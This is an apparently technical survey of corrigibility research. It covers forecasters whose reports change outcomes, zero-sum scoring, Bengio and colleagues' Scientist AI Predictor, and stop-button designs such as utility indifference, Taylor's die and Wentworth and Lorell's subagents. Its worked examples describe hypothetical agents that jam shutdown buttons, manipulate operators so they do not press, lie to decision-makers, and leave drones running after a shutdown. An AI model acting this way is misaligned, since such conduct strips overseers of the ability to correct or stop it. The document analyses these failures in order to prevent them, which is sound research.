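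Most networks learn in smaller steps. After a report of o, let y be 1 if a run happens and 0 if it doesn't. The usual method nudges the report in the direction that would have improved the score −(y − o)² with y held fixed. That direction is 2(y − o), which averages 2(f(o) − o) over many days. This is the accuracy part of the earlier formula. The influence part is missing because the calculation leaves out how a different report would have changed y. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating which way to adjust a system.

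Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the scoring rule, this average adjustment is zero only at fixed points. They also prove that training by this adjustment settles at a nearby fixed point if readers respond weakly enough there. For squared error, this means the true chance must change by less than one point for each one-point change in the report.

Where training starts determines which fixed point the newspaper's system reaches. When the report is between 10% and 60%, the true chance of a run is lower than the report, so training pulls the report down to 10%. When the report is between 60% and 90%, the true chance is higher, so training pulls the report up to 90%. A system that starts at 55% therefore leaves the bank fairly safe, while one that starts at 65% leaves it likely to suffer a run. Still, neither system has an incentive to make the day predictable, and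 both end with accurate reports, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues think such systems would probably be safer than ones that maximise their scores.

A stop-gradient makes a forecaster ignore the effects of its reports in a different way than the erasures do. The indifferent forecaster compares its reports using the 20% chance of a run when nobody reads them, whereas a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient uses the chance that its current report has produced. If it already publishes 92% and the resulting panic has made the chance of a run 92%, then 92% is the right answer by its standard, and training leaves it there.

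Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference as a game in which one player chooses the report and the other chooses the probability that the report should match. If they choose at the same time, each takes the other's choice as given, and they can settle only at a fixed point. If the reporting player moves first, it anticipates the response and chooses the report with the best score. Similarly, in betting markets where each trader is too small to move the price much, no trader gains by steering the outcome, so the market price ends up close to a fixed point.

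The protection disappears if anything in the process compares reports by the scores they actually led to. Reinforcement learning does this directly, because it tries out answers and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Using it on forecasts that people are acting on would bring back the influence part of the formula. Searching over training settings and keeping whichever scored highest would do the same, even if each run used a stop-gradient.

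*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists further routes. A network might learn to search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score. A network trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it can affect events. Economic competition can also select for influence. If one firm's forecaster publishes 20% each morning and another's publishes 92%, clients of the first will see an average error of 0.16 and clients of the second about 0.07. Customers who choose by track record will buy the second forecaster, which causes runs, even if nobody trained it to cause them.

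### Scoring two forecasters against each other

A forecast changes its outcome through people's reactions to it, so the employer could ask what will happen under each possible reaction. Suppose only a central bank reads the forecast, and it can either lend to the bank or do nothing. The forecaster gives the bank's chance of survival in each case. The true chances are 50% with a loan and 25% without. Once the central bank has chosen, the forecast has no further effect, and the employer can score the forecast for that choice.

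The forecaster can still influence which choice the central bank makes. Hudson illustrates this with an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, with the same probabilities. If the forecaster is honest, the central bank lends, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that a loan would leave only a 20% chance of survival, the central bank doesn't lend. The forecaster is then scored on its honest forecast of 25% for survival without a loan, which has an expected error of 0.1875. The false claim isn't penalized because the loan is never made. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent such lies by a single forecaster if the central bank always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the employer doesn't have to write its preferences into the rule.

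One remedy is for the central bank to choose at random and give every action some chance, but it would then have to be willing to take terrible actions occasionally. Hudson instead uses two or more forecasters and pays each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, squared errors, a true chance q and reports a and b, the expected payment to the first is

(q − b)² − (q − a)².

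The variance of the outcome cancels out because it adds the same amount to both errors. A forecaster that makes the outcome more predictable therefore lowers its rival's error as much as its own.

The central bank also needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the bank believes the more favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. The table shows what happens when forecaster B is honest.

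| Forecaster A's report | Central bank's action | A's error | B's error | A's payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Lends | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "20% with a loan" | Lends | 0.34 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| "60% without a loan" | Stands aside | 0.31 | 0.1875 | −0.1225 |

If both forecasters claimed that a loan would leave only a 20% chance, the central bank would not lend and both would get zero. This joint lie is unstable because either forecaster could then earn 0.09 at the other's expense by returning to the honest figure, which would lead the central bank to lend. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning any set of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone, the central bank takes its best action and all forecasters report honestly about that action. A further theorem shows that only zero-sum payments of this kind have this property.

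Forecasters have a weaker reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes. They can still be penalized for a very inaccurate forecast, because a rival may be able to make the central bank take the action and expose the error, but moderate errors can persist. The proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, Hudson found that models trained on the zero-sum objective did not learn to manipulate, despite an incentive to do so. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster and more fully than removing the incentive did.

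Hudson's definition of equilibrium holds the other forecasters' reports fixed, as CDT would. Two copies of one program that follow EDT might reason differently. If each is certain that the other will give the same report, each expects a payment of zero whatever it says, so it has no reason to manipulate the central bank or to be honest. The employer would therefore do better to use forecasters that don't expect their reports to match.

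### A predictor that intervenes on its own answers

Bengio and colleagues try to remove the forecaster's stake in the outcome through training. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI Predictor, answers queries of the form "how probable is y, given x?", with x and y stated in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world and conditioning on a fixed collection of data. Before training, a separate process labels each item either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as a communication, which records only that someone said it. A threatening letter in the data is then evidence about its writer, and training does not reward the Predictor for writing like that.

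The design separates the Predictor's estimate from the figure that the system releases. The released figure is a variable in the causal model, and the Predictor must evaluate it by intervening on it. To find out what publishing 92% would do, the operators ask for P(run | do(publish 92%)). Supposing that the system publishes 92% can therefore change only the Predictor's expectations about the future, not its beliefs about the bank's loans.

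On the morning with extra customers, the answers would be 20% for publishing 20%, 92% for publishing 60%, and 92% for publishing 92%. Bengio and colleagues ask for a released figure q that satisfies

q = Q(run | do(publish q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate. This is the fixed-point condition, and the figures 20% and 92% meet it while 60% does not. The Predictor doesn't choose between them. The surrounding program code, which they call the scaffold, makes the choice by explicit criteria that people can audit. It could, for example, prefer the figure with the lower predicted chance of harm and publish 20%. If no figure meets the condition, it can release one that comes close.

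The scaffold can also withhold an answer. It compares the log-odds of a specified harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the release. If the harm is a run, its log-odds are ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 if the scaffold withholds the forecast and ln(0.92 / 0.08) = 2.44 if it publishes 92%. This is an increase of 3.83, so if the operators allow an increase of at most 1, the scaffold withholds the forecast.

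The system as a whole therefore does act on consequences, as the protective forecaster from the beginning of the discussion does. The operators have to specify which harms count, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The advantage is that the preference is in code that people can read, while the estimates come from a network whose training gave it no such preference.

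### Predicting consequences and being selected for them

Requirement 3.36 is supposed to keep preferences out of the network. It bars the training objective, the update method and the choice among saved versions of the Predictor from containing any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. This covers actual, predicted and desired consequences.

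The requirement still lets the Predictor learn about consequences. It can train on questions about what a published warning would do to depositors, and it loses points if its answer differs from the posterior. If a warning later causes a run, the developers can add that run to the data for a future version, like any other event. But they can't deploy two versions for a month, one that publishes 20% and one that publishes 92%, then keep the one with the lower error. The 92% version would win because its warnings would make runs almost certain. The developers would then have selected it for causing runs, even if they looked only at accuracy.

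Bengio and colleagues suggest a training objective that uses the stop-gradient again. One part fits the Predictor's explanations to past data. The other trains its forecasts to follow from those explanations, which it treats as constants, so forecast errors cannot change them. They say they have not analysed whether this is enough to meet their formal definition of a training process that ignores consequences.

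Requirement 3.36 applies to a training process, so it does not cover competition between firms. If customers drop forecasters with poor track records and developers copy the survivors, the market selects for consequences in the way Hudson describes, even though each training run could still satisfy the requirement.

### The symmetry

An explicit signal is fairly easy to look for in the training code. To capture the absence of hidden preferences as well, Bengio and colleagues define a symmetry. Their Definition 5.1 uses relabellings of the possible histories of the world. A relabelling σ qualifies if it is reversible, leaves the past unchanged, and preserves every prior probability. For example, σ could exchange heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, but it must also exchange everything that depends on the toss, such as a parade that would follow heads and a strike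 that would follow tails.

Definition 5.2 then calls a Predictor consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Two futures must be treated the same way if nothing in the past or the prior distinguishes them. An objective is invariant if it gives Q and its relabelled version the same score. A training process is invariant if relabelling the Predictor before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged. Training must be invariant even though the Predictor usually isn't while learning, because a partly trained network makes asymmetric errors.

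The Bayesian posterior has the symmetry, and the proof takes three steps. Write P₀ for the prior, D for the data and Pₙ for the posterior. By definition,

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D).

The data lie in the past, so σ leaves D unchanged and we can replace D with σD. The numerator and denominator are then prior probabilities of relabelled events, and σ preserves prior probabilities. The fraction therefore equals P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D), which is Pₙ(y | x).

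An objective that rewards a preferred future lacks the symmetry. Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, and the objective scores one higher because deploying it tends to bring about heads. If we exchange heads and tails everywhere, the same objective should now score the other higher. But an objective with the symmetry gives each Predictor the same score before and after the exchange, so its ranking cannot reverse. Bengio and colleagues call this a claim rather than a theorem and leave the exact relation between the symmetry and Requirement 3.36 to future work.

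### Steering a random walk

Their main example is a walk along the whole numbers. At each step the position z rises or falls by 1. The chance that it rises equals the published forecast of that chance, limited to between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range comes true, so the Predictor could steer the walk without a test of its accuracy detecting it.

The relevant relabelling is a mirror image, which exchanges left and right in both the random noise and the published forecasts. Under the example's assumptions it preserves the prior. An invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

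Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

If the forecaster gives a 70% chance of a step to the right from position 3, it must give a 30% chance from position −3. To steer the walk to position 5 from any position, it would have to push right from both 3 and −3, which the equation doesn't allow. At position 0 it must forecast 50%, so it can't favour either side there.

The symmetry allows a Predictor to pull the walk towards 0, by pushing left from positive positions and right from negative ones, because this policy is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection against a pull towards a target that it leaves in place. A Predictor could also pull towards 5 on the right and towards −5 on the left, with chance determining which side the walk ends up on.

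More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring, and the starting point shifts by a random amount after deployment. Every position is then equivalent to every other, so an invariant Predictor cannot steer the walk to a particular position. But the protection covers only events whose equivalents the Predictor's query language can express, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how often that holds.

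This matters in the bank example, where a relabelling could simply exchange a run with a quiet day only if both had the same probability given the past. Normally they don't, so the symmetry doesn't directly forbid a Predictor from favouring runs. Protection against this has to come from the accuracy of its estimates, the ban on selecting for consequences, and the scaffold's choice between 20% and 92%.

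### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even a neutral training process might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it, with the safeguard that withholds answers, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. They mean harms that require many coordinated mistakes, such as an escape from human oversight, and exclude harm from isolated honest errors or deliberate misuse.

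They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the posterior, as the training objective measures it. Two quantities then limit the danger. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the random settings from which training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. At every stage of training,

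probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In the proof, the share of dangerous Predictors within each band starts at no more than R_shell, and training multiplies it by no more than C_bad. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed the product of the two numbers. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies. The theorem is therefore useful only if the product is small, and Bengio and colleagues support this with arguments rather than measurements.

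To suggest how small R_shell might be, they imagine a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Serious harm to 100 users might require the Predictor to miss the danger in 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If it misses each one independently with probability 1%, the chance that it misses them all is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They say the calculation is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

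The result depends heavily on whether the misses are independent. A network that fails to detect one kind of manipulation may fail on every reply of that kind. If a single blind spot with a probability of 1% explained all 10,000 misses, the chance of the whole pattern would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues give a more technical version of the argument, in which dangerous patterns are rare because they occupy few of the many dimensions in which Predictors can differ. They acknowledge that these patterns can stop being rare if the harmful errors align with changes that the training objective hardly penalises. The main uncertainty about R_shell is therefore how strongly a real network's errors are correlated.

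Their case for a small C_bad rests on Requirement 3.36. Training receives no signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it can favour them only if danger happens to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy or coherence. This also applies to a network with a hidden goal, which would have to make the same coordinated errors to cause the harm and so would already count among the dangerous Predictors. The argument makes deliberate selection for danger unlikely, but it does not quantify accidental selection. They propose checking whether quantities that guide training, such as the size of its adjustments, can predict which of several equally accurate Predictors are dangerous.

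A reader who doubts the bound can rely on a simpler result in the paper's appendix. With enough computing power the Predictor approaches the posterior, so the system eventually becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result doesn't require C_bad to be small, but it offers no protection in the meantime. It also assumes that the safeguard works well when the estimates are right. That assumption could fail if many releases, each acceptable alone, added up to serious harm.

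Bengio and colleagues call invariant training a strong requirement that is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. They hope developers can instead build it into the objective. The sizes of R_shell and C_bad are also impossible to calculate directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors within one narrow band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it, because they might be hard to find.

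## Tying a reward switch to events the agent cannot influence

So far the employer has wanted an agent to ignore an effect altogether. It is harder to make an agent respond to an event without trying to cause or prevent it. The usual example is a stop button. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, doesn't try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often interfere with the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

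The obvious reward is a simple switch. Write B for the event that the button goes down, U_a for the utility of normal work and U_b for the utility of shutting down. If the agent gets U_b when B occurs and U_a otherwise, a policy π is worth

V(π) = P(B | π) × E(U_b | B, π) + P(not B | π) × E(U_a | not B, π).

The agent can raise its expected utility by changing the probability that the button is pressed. Suppose the agent values work at 10 and shutting down at 1. A 20% chance of a press lowers its expected utility from 10 to 8.2, so it would give up to 1.8 to jam the button. If the two values were reversed, it would press the button itself. One remedy is to compensate the agent for the difference. Another is to attach the two rewards to events whose probabilities the agent can't change.

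### The robot that gives everyone a wristband

The concert robot from Armstrong and O'Rourke has the same problem, with a wristband in place of a button. Its reward has two parts. At the door it receives

R_a = −I_p − I_i,

where I_p is 1 if a human fines it for a mistake and I_i is 1 if it asks for ID. At the bar it receives

R_d = I_d × (2I_w − 1),

where I_d is 1 if it serves a drink and I_w is 1 if the customer has a wristband.

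Two out of three people who look young are teenagers, so a wristband for one of them brings a fine with probability 2/3 × 1/100 = 2/300 and otherwise leads to a sale. The expected reward is

298/300 − 2/300 = 296/300, or about 0.987.

Refusing the wristband is worth zero on average, because the fine and the sale cancel out in the rare case where a human finds that the person is an adult. For someone who looks adult, giving a wristband is worth 298/300. Averaging over both groups gives Armstrong and O'Rourke's totals of 149/300 for the selective policy and 99/100 for giving everyone a wristband.

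Larger fines would create another problem. A fine of 250 would stop the robot from giving wristbands to people who look young, but the robot would then ask all of them for ID, which the venue also wants to avoid.

### Asking what would have happened

The policy counterfactual ties the reward to a hypothetical event. The designer chooses a default policy π₀, which the agent never has to follow. Y is then defined as "X would happen if the agent always followed π₀". For the robot, X is the customer having a wristband and π₀ is asking everyone for ID. Under that policy, adults would get wristbands and teenagers wouldn't, so Y is true exactly when the customer is an adult.

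To calculate Y, take each possible initial state s of the world and work out I_X(π₀, s), the chance of X if the agent followed the default policy from there. The agent may not know the initial state, so the formula weights each state by its probability given the history h:

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) × I_X(π₀, s).

The agent then receives R₀ weighted by I_Y and R₁ weighted by 1 − I_Y.

Theorem 7 in Armstrong and O'Rourke shows that Y is unriggable. The chance I_X(π₀, s) is defined for one fixed policy, so nothing the agent actually does can change it. The initial state is already set when the agent first acts, so the agent can learn about it but not change it. Y is also uninfluenceable, so the agent can't do what the chess player did when it reversed its own reward before the toss.

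With this reward, serving a drink is worth 2I_Y − 1, where I_Y is the probability that the customer is an adult. This is 1/3 for a customer who looks adult and −1/3 for one who looks young, and handing out a wristband changes neither figure. The table assumes that the robot responds to any correction a human makes.

| Policy | Average if the reward depends on the wristband | Average if the reward depends on Y |
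|---|---|---|
| Wristbands and drinks for people who look adult | 0.497 | 0.167 |
| Wristbands and drinks for everyone | 0.990 | 0 |

The default policy doesn't need to perform well, because it is only used to define the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke's default policy would earn −1 per customer under the original reward, partly because it serves drinks at random.

The same method has a serious drawback for a stop button. Suppose the default policy is to do nothing, so the reward depends on whether people would have pressed the button on an idle agent. One operator in ten is so wary that he would press it anyway, while the rest press only if something goes wrong. The agent starts its machines and floods the floor with solvent, and the operator presses the button. Because any operator would have done so, the press is no evidence about whether this one is wary. I_Y therefore stays at 10%, and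 the agent still gives 90% of the weight to its normal work.

A real press can therefore influence this agent only by giving it evidence about the initial conditions. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the policy counterfactual doesn't suit people who want to use X to control the agent in the actual world.

### Letting a random mechanism decide

The causal counterfactual goes back to the real event X and adds two auxiliary events, Y₁ and Y₀. The agent should pursue R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't, and it receives

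R = I_Y₀ × R₀ + I_Y₁ × R₁.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's Definition 10 requires both auxiliary events, Y₁ and Y₀, to be unriggable and each to be statistically independent of the reward attached to it. Y₁ must never be more probable than X would be under the policy that does most to prevent X, and Y₀ must never be more probable than "not X" would be under the policy that does most to bring X about. After any history, at least one auxiliary event must still be possible, since otherwise the agent would have nothing left to gain.

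To prove Theorem 11, suppose that X has happened and the agent can't undo it. The probability of "not X" is then zero, so the probability of Y₀ is also zero and the first term disappears. Because Y₁ is independent of R₁, the expected value of the remaining term is P(Y₁ | h) × E(R₁ | h, π). The agent's policy affects only the second factor, so the agent maximises R₁. By the same argument, it maximises R₀ once it is certain that X won't happen.

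At the concert, the auxiliary events come from the human identity checks. Y₀ is "a human checked this person, who is an adult" and Y₁ is "a human checked this person, who is not an adult". Each event depends on the person's age and a random draw, and has a probability of 0.5%. The reward for a drink is 1 if Y₀ occurs, −1 if Y₁ occurs, and 0 if no human checked the person.

Checked adults end up with wristbands and checked teenagers don't, whatever the robot did at the door. Giving out extra wristbands therefore doesn't increase the reward the robot expects at the bar, which is 0.005 per person under either policy in the table. The policies differ only in their fines, which average 1/300 if the robot gives wristbands to people who look adult and 1/200 if it gives them to everyone, so it goes back to judging by appearance.

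Yet the actual wristband still determines what the robot does at the bar. If a customer looked adult and still has the wristband the robot gave them, the chance that a human checked them and found an adult is 2/299, and the chance that a human checked them and found a teenager is zero, so serving them is worth about 0.0067. For a customer who looked young and has no wristband, the two chances are reversed, so serving them is worth about -0.0067.

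### Taylor's three-sided die

Jessica Taylor, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, applies the idea to a button that people can press only at a particular time t. A three-sided die, which the agent can't see, decides how the button works:

- With a small probability ε it shows a, and a hidden mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes.
- With probability ε it shows b, and the mechanism pushes the button down.
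- With probability 1 − 2ε it shows neither, and the button responds to force in the ordinary way.

The agent's utility is

U = q × [a] × U_a + (1 − q) × [b] × U_b,

where a bracket is 1 if the die shows that letter and 0 otherwise, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. On average this comes to roughly

ε × ( q × E(U_a | do(not B)) + (1 − q) × E(U_b | do(B)) ).

The mechanism triggered by the die physically carries out graph surgery. When it acts, it overrides everything that normally moves the button, just as surgery deletes the arrows into a variable. Because a random roll triggers it, the fact that it acted is not evidence about anything else.

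Suppose the agent runs a paperclip factory. U_a counts paperclips in thousands, and U_b is 10 if everything is off by evening and 0 if not. People have a 20% chance of pressing the button, and jamming it uses enough metal to make 100 paperclips. The last column leaves out the common factor ε and sets q to 1/2.

| Plan | U_a if the button stays up | U_b if it goes down | Value with the simple switch | Value with the die |
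|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that nobody can stop | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| The same, with the button jammed | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 4.95 |
| Machines that stop on command | 9 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| The same, with the button jammed | 8.9 | 10 | 8.9 | 9.45 |

With the simple switch, the agent jams the button and builds machines that nobody can stop. With the die, it builds machines that stop on command and leaves the button alone, because pushing or jamming the button makes no difference in the cases that count.

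At time t the agent sees whether the button is pressed. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and the button is pressed, the chance that the mechanism pressed it is only about 0.5%. The agent still shuts down, because the die cannot have shown a and the agent can now gain only from U_b. Taylor expects that before t the agent will acquire resources and put off important decisions until it knows which utility function to pursue.

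The weight q determines how well the agent prepares for a press. When q is above 10/11, the best plan is again the one with the machines that nobody can stop. When q is very close to 1, the design becomes a variant of the compensation method, whose agent plans as if no press will come. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) call Taylor's approach causal indifference and see the agent's preparation for a press as its main advantage. An agent that plans for a press has a reason not to create helpers that would carry on after a shutdown.

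### What indifference does not prevent

Carey and Everitt also give conditions under which causal indifference ensures safe shutdown. The person must be vigilant, requesting a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. The agent must be cautious, so that stopping it would not leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility. If the best policies under the objective have both properties, and at least one policy obeys every request, then a large enough penalty for failing to shut down produces an agent that obeys. The result assumes vigilance, so the designers have to secure it by some other means.

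Their counterexample shows how the objective can fail. A person wants the agent to shut down half the time. Manipulation may stop them from asking, and it earns the agent a small bonus. The objective fixes the request by intervention, so changing what the person asks for doesn't count for or against manipulation. The agent therefore manipulates to get the bonus. The resulting policy has an expected value of −1/4 for the person, which is worse than shutting the agent down.

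*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a post whose author independently reinvented Taylor's approach, gives a more everyday version. The agent makes no serious effort to press its own button, but it won't avoid standing on the button if someone leaves it on the floor.

### When people press and nothing happens

The agent in these examples harms people only as a side effect. Taylor's main objection, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that the die can also give the agent a motive to work against people.

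When the die shows a in the factory, the mechanism holds the button up even if people push it to stop the agent. Those people conclude that the button is broken and try something else, such as bombs. If they succeed, the agent makes no paperclips. This matters to the agent because the term with U_a covers exactly the worlds where the button stays up, including those where people pushed it.

With a 20% chance that people push, and bombs certain to follow if the button fails, the machines that stop on command are now worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 in these worlds instead of 9. Suppose the agent can make sure beforehand that nobody will use bombs, at a cost of 0.5. It then expects 8.5. Averaging with the 10 it expects when the mechanism pushes the button down gives

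no precautions: (7.2 + 10) / 2 = 8.6

precautions: (8.5 + 10) / 2 = 9.25.

The agent therefore takes precautions, and it takes them every time because it can't see the die, even though in 998 cases out of 1,000 the mechanism does nothing and the button would have worked. Taylor's example is psychological manipulation. If the agent talks people out of using bombs, they may also no longer want to press the button.

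This breaks Definition 10's requirement that each auxiliary event be independent of its reward. If the button stays up without the mechanism, nobody pushed it and the factory makes 9, but if the mechanism held it up, the factory makes 7.2 on average.

People could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but Taylor finds this brittle and unrealistic. In the factory example, precautions that reduce the agent's utility by 0.5 are worthwhile if it thinks the chance that people will break the promise is above 28%. If the precautions reduce utility by only 0.01, the threshold is 0.6%.

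### How the rare worlds differ from ordinary ones

Taylor attributes the problem to the agent disregarding the worlds that hold most of the actual probability. In the worlds it does care about, the button has an unusual relation to the people around it. The table gives the probability of each combination if people want to press the button 20% of the time and a and b count equally.

| | Ordinary worlds | Worlds that count for the agent |
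|---|---|---|
| People want to press, button goes down | 20% | 10% |
| People want to press, button stays up | 0% | 10% |
| People don't want to press, button goes down | 0% | 40% |
| People don't want to press, button stays up | 80% | 40% |

Half of the time, the button does the opposite of what people want. The second row leads to resistance, and the third could cause a similar conflict, because people who see their factory stop for no reason may try to restart it, and an agent pursuing U_b would want to prevent that.

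The agent also ignores ordinary warnings. According to *Stop buttons and causal graphs*, it doesn't respond to a hand moving towards the button and reacts only when the button goes down. If the factory takes an hour to wind down and the operator announces at noon that he will press the button at one, the agent keeps the same weights on U_a and U_b and doesn't start winding down early. It will also lose bets about the button to anyone who knows that people who try to press it usually succeed, for the same reason that an agent paid only if E occurs will bet on E at any odds.

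The concert checks cause less trouble because they make the wristband accurate. Everyone at the venue expects that, so nobody has a reason to resist.

### Intervening on what people want

One proposed repair is to intervene further back. *Stop button*, a 2021 post by a writer using the name tailcalled, leaves the button to work normally and intervenes on whether people want to press it. The agent's utility is

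U = B_s + V_f.

B_s measures whether the button goes down and the agent stops in a world where somebody tries to press it. V_f is the value of the agent's normal work in a world where nobody tries to press it. In both worlds, the button's state now matches what people want. When the agent plans its normal work, it no longer has to account for people whose button has failed, because nobody in that world is trying to press the button.

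The agent also has some reason to keep the button working. If people trusted the agent so much that they destroyed the button, B_s would fall, so the agent would do better to persuade them to keep it.

The post lists several flaws. Since people might trip on the way to the button, the agent would want to watch them closely for any wish to press it and then press it for them. It would have no reason to connect its other projects to the button. In one scenario, the agent stops when people press the button, but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both terms are still high. The agent's model of the world would also need a separate variable for what people want, which designers may not know how to identify.

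An exchange below *Stop button* concerns a proposal to train the agent in simulations that force people either to want a shutdown or not to want one. A critic replied that nothing forces people's wishes in the real world, so the agent would be in a situation unlike any it had trained on, and the guarantees from training would no longer hold. The agent might work out that no such intervention was in force and lock the doors to the button while it waited for one.

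The author answered that the simulations include whatever the agent has already done. If the agent had built a lockable lair, some simulations would make people want to stop it at that point, and training would then discourage it from locking the doors. Making people want to press when they already do also changes nothing, so a real wish to press should look familiar to the agent.

The critic was not persuaded, because training can produce general skills that also work in situations where they were never directly rewarded. Evolution selected humans for problem-solving and for enjoying sex, and together these led people to invent condoms, which evolution had never selected them to do. An agent that is good at working out its situation might likewise discover which worlds affect its reward. The exchange is about hypothetical systems, and neither side had experimental evidence.

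The follow-up post *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* moves further away from rewarding outcomes. It proposes rewarding the agent for a causal connection in which people's decisions determine what happens.

### Two subagents with vetoes

In *A shutdown problem proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell keep the intervention on the button but replace Taylor's average with a negotiation between two subagents. The work subagent maximises E(U_a | do(not B)), and the shutdown subagent maximises E(U_b | do(B)). If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

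The work subagent acts as though the button will certainly stay up, so it will promise the shutdown subagent full control if the button goes down. The shutdown subagent will just as readily promise the work subagent full control if the button stays up. Once the button's position is known, the subagent promised control for that position controls the agent.

The vetoes prevent a large gain in one world from outweighing a disaster in the other. If the unstoppable machines made 100 thousand paperclips, Taylor's average would favour them by 50 to 9.5. The shutdown subagent would veto them, because they give it 0 and doing nothing gives it 10. But machines that stop on command also give it 10, so it gains nothing by accepting those. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the shutdown subagent will veto everything unless it can do better than the default.

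One reader thought both subagents would accept a plan he had found for manipulating the button. Three situations are equally likely: the button goes down, it stays up, or the agent gains control of it. The first two are worth 0 to each subagent. The third is worth 6 to the work subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent.

| What the agent does if it gains control | E(U_a \| not B) | E(U_b \| B) |
|---|---|---|
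| Presses the button | 0 | −3 |
| Leaves the button up | 3 | 0 |

The reader concluded that both subagents would prefer to leave the button up by using conditioning where the proposal uses intervention. Under intervention, each subagent averages over all three situations, so the work subagent expects 2 under do(not B) and the shutdown subagent expects −2 under do(B), whatever the agent does with the button. Conditioning made leaving the button up look like a gain because it moves the situation from the shutdown subagent's average to the work subagent's, without improving it for either of them.

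In a reply below *A shutdown problem proposal*, a defender of the design concedes that intervening probably brings CDT's usual difficulties with problems like Newcomb's, and suggests intervening on every simulated copy of the button at once to address them.

Another reader pointed out a danger when the button remains available for many rounds. The work subagent could propose a successor that pursues U_a forever if nobody presses in the first round. The shutdown subagent, which acts as though the press will come in that round, would have no reason to object. Wentworth and Lorell's extended version has a separate subagent for each time at which the first press could come, so a subagent that expects the press in round five would have reason to veto that successor.

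The agent also still makes bad bets. One suggested fix is to add a subagent that uses the unaltered model of the world and cares only about winning bets against the others. Its bets would correct the agent's probabilities, but nobody in the discussion could say whether they would also bring back a motive to influence the button. The design also doesn't make the agent protect the button or the people who might press it. If an action would kill the operators as a side effect, neither subagent would oppose it for that reason.

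### Requiring obedience directly

Carey and Everitt propose a method that doesn't depend on indifference. The agent maximises its normal reward, but only among policies that are cautious, obey every shutdown request and keep the person vigilant. If such a policy exists, the method finds one by construction. But vigilance and caution are hard to define because they depend on what is good for the person. A designer who could write that down exactly would have much less need for a stop button, and any mistake in the definition removes the guarantee. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the person, or penalising large and irreversible effects.

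Thornley's post *The shutdown problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between any two courses of events that differ in length. Pressing the shutdown button at noon and pressing it at midnight lead to courses of different lengths, so such an agent would not prefer either.

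## Compensating the agent for an event it can influence

Taylor's die gives the agent no reason to influence the button, because the agent's reward depends on a hidden mechanism instead. An older method, utility indifference, leaves the reward tied to the real button and compensates the agent for whatever it loses when the button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues gave a version of it in *Corrigibility* (2015).

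Let a be the agent's first act and B a press of the button. U_N is the agent's utility function when nobody presses the button, and U_S is the one it should follow after a press, when it ought to shut down. (They play the same roles as U_a and U_b in the factory.) The compensated utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S − E(U_S | a, B) + E(U_N | a, not B) if somebody does.

The compensation subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down and adds the value it would have expected without a press. Suppose again that work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 1. After a press the agent gets 1 − 1 + 10 = 10, the same as without one, so it wouldn't give up anything to jam the button.

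The general case takes one line of algebra:

E(U | a) = P(not B | a) × E(U_N | a, not B) + P(B | a) × [E(U_S | a, B) − E(U_S | a, B) + E(U_N | a, not B)].

The terms in U_S cancel, which leaves the same expectation in both branches. Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

E(U | a) = E(U_N | a, not B).

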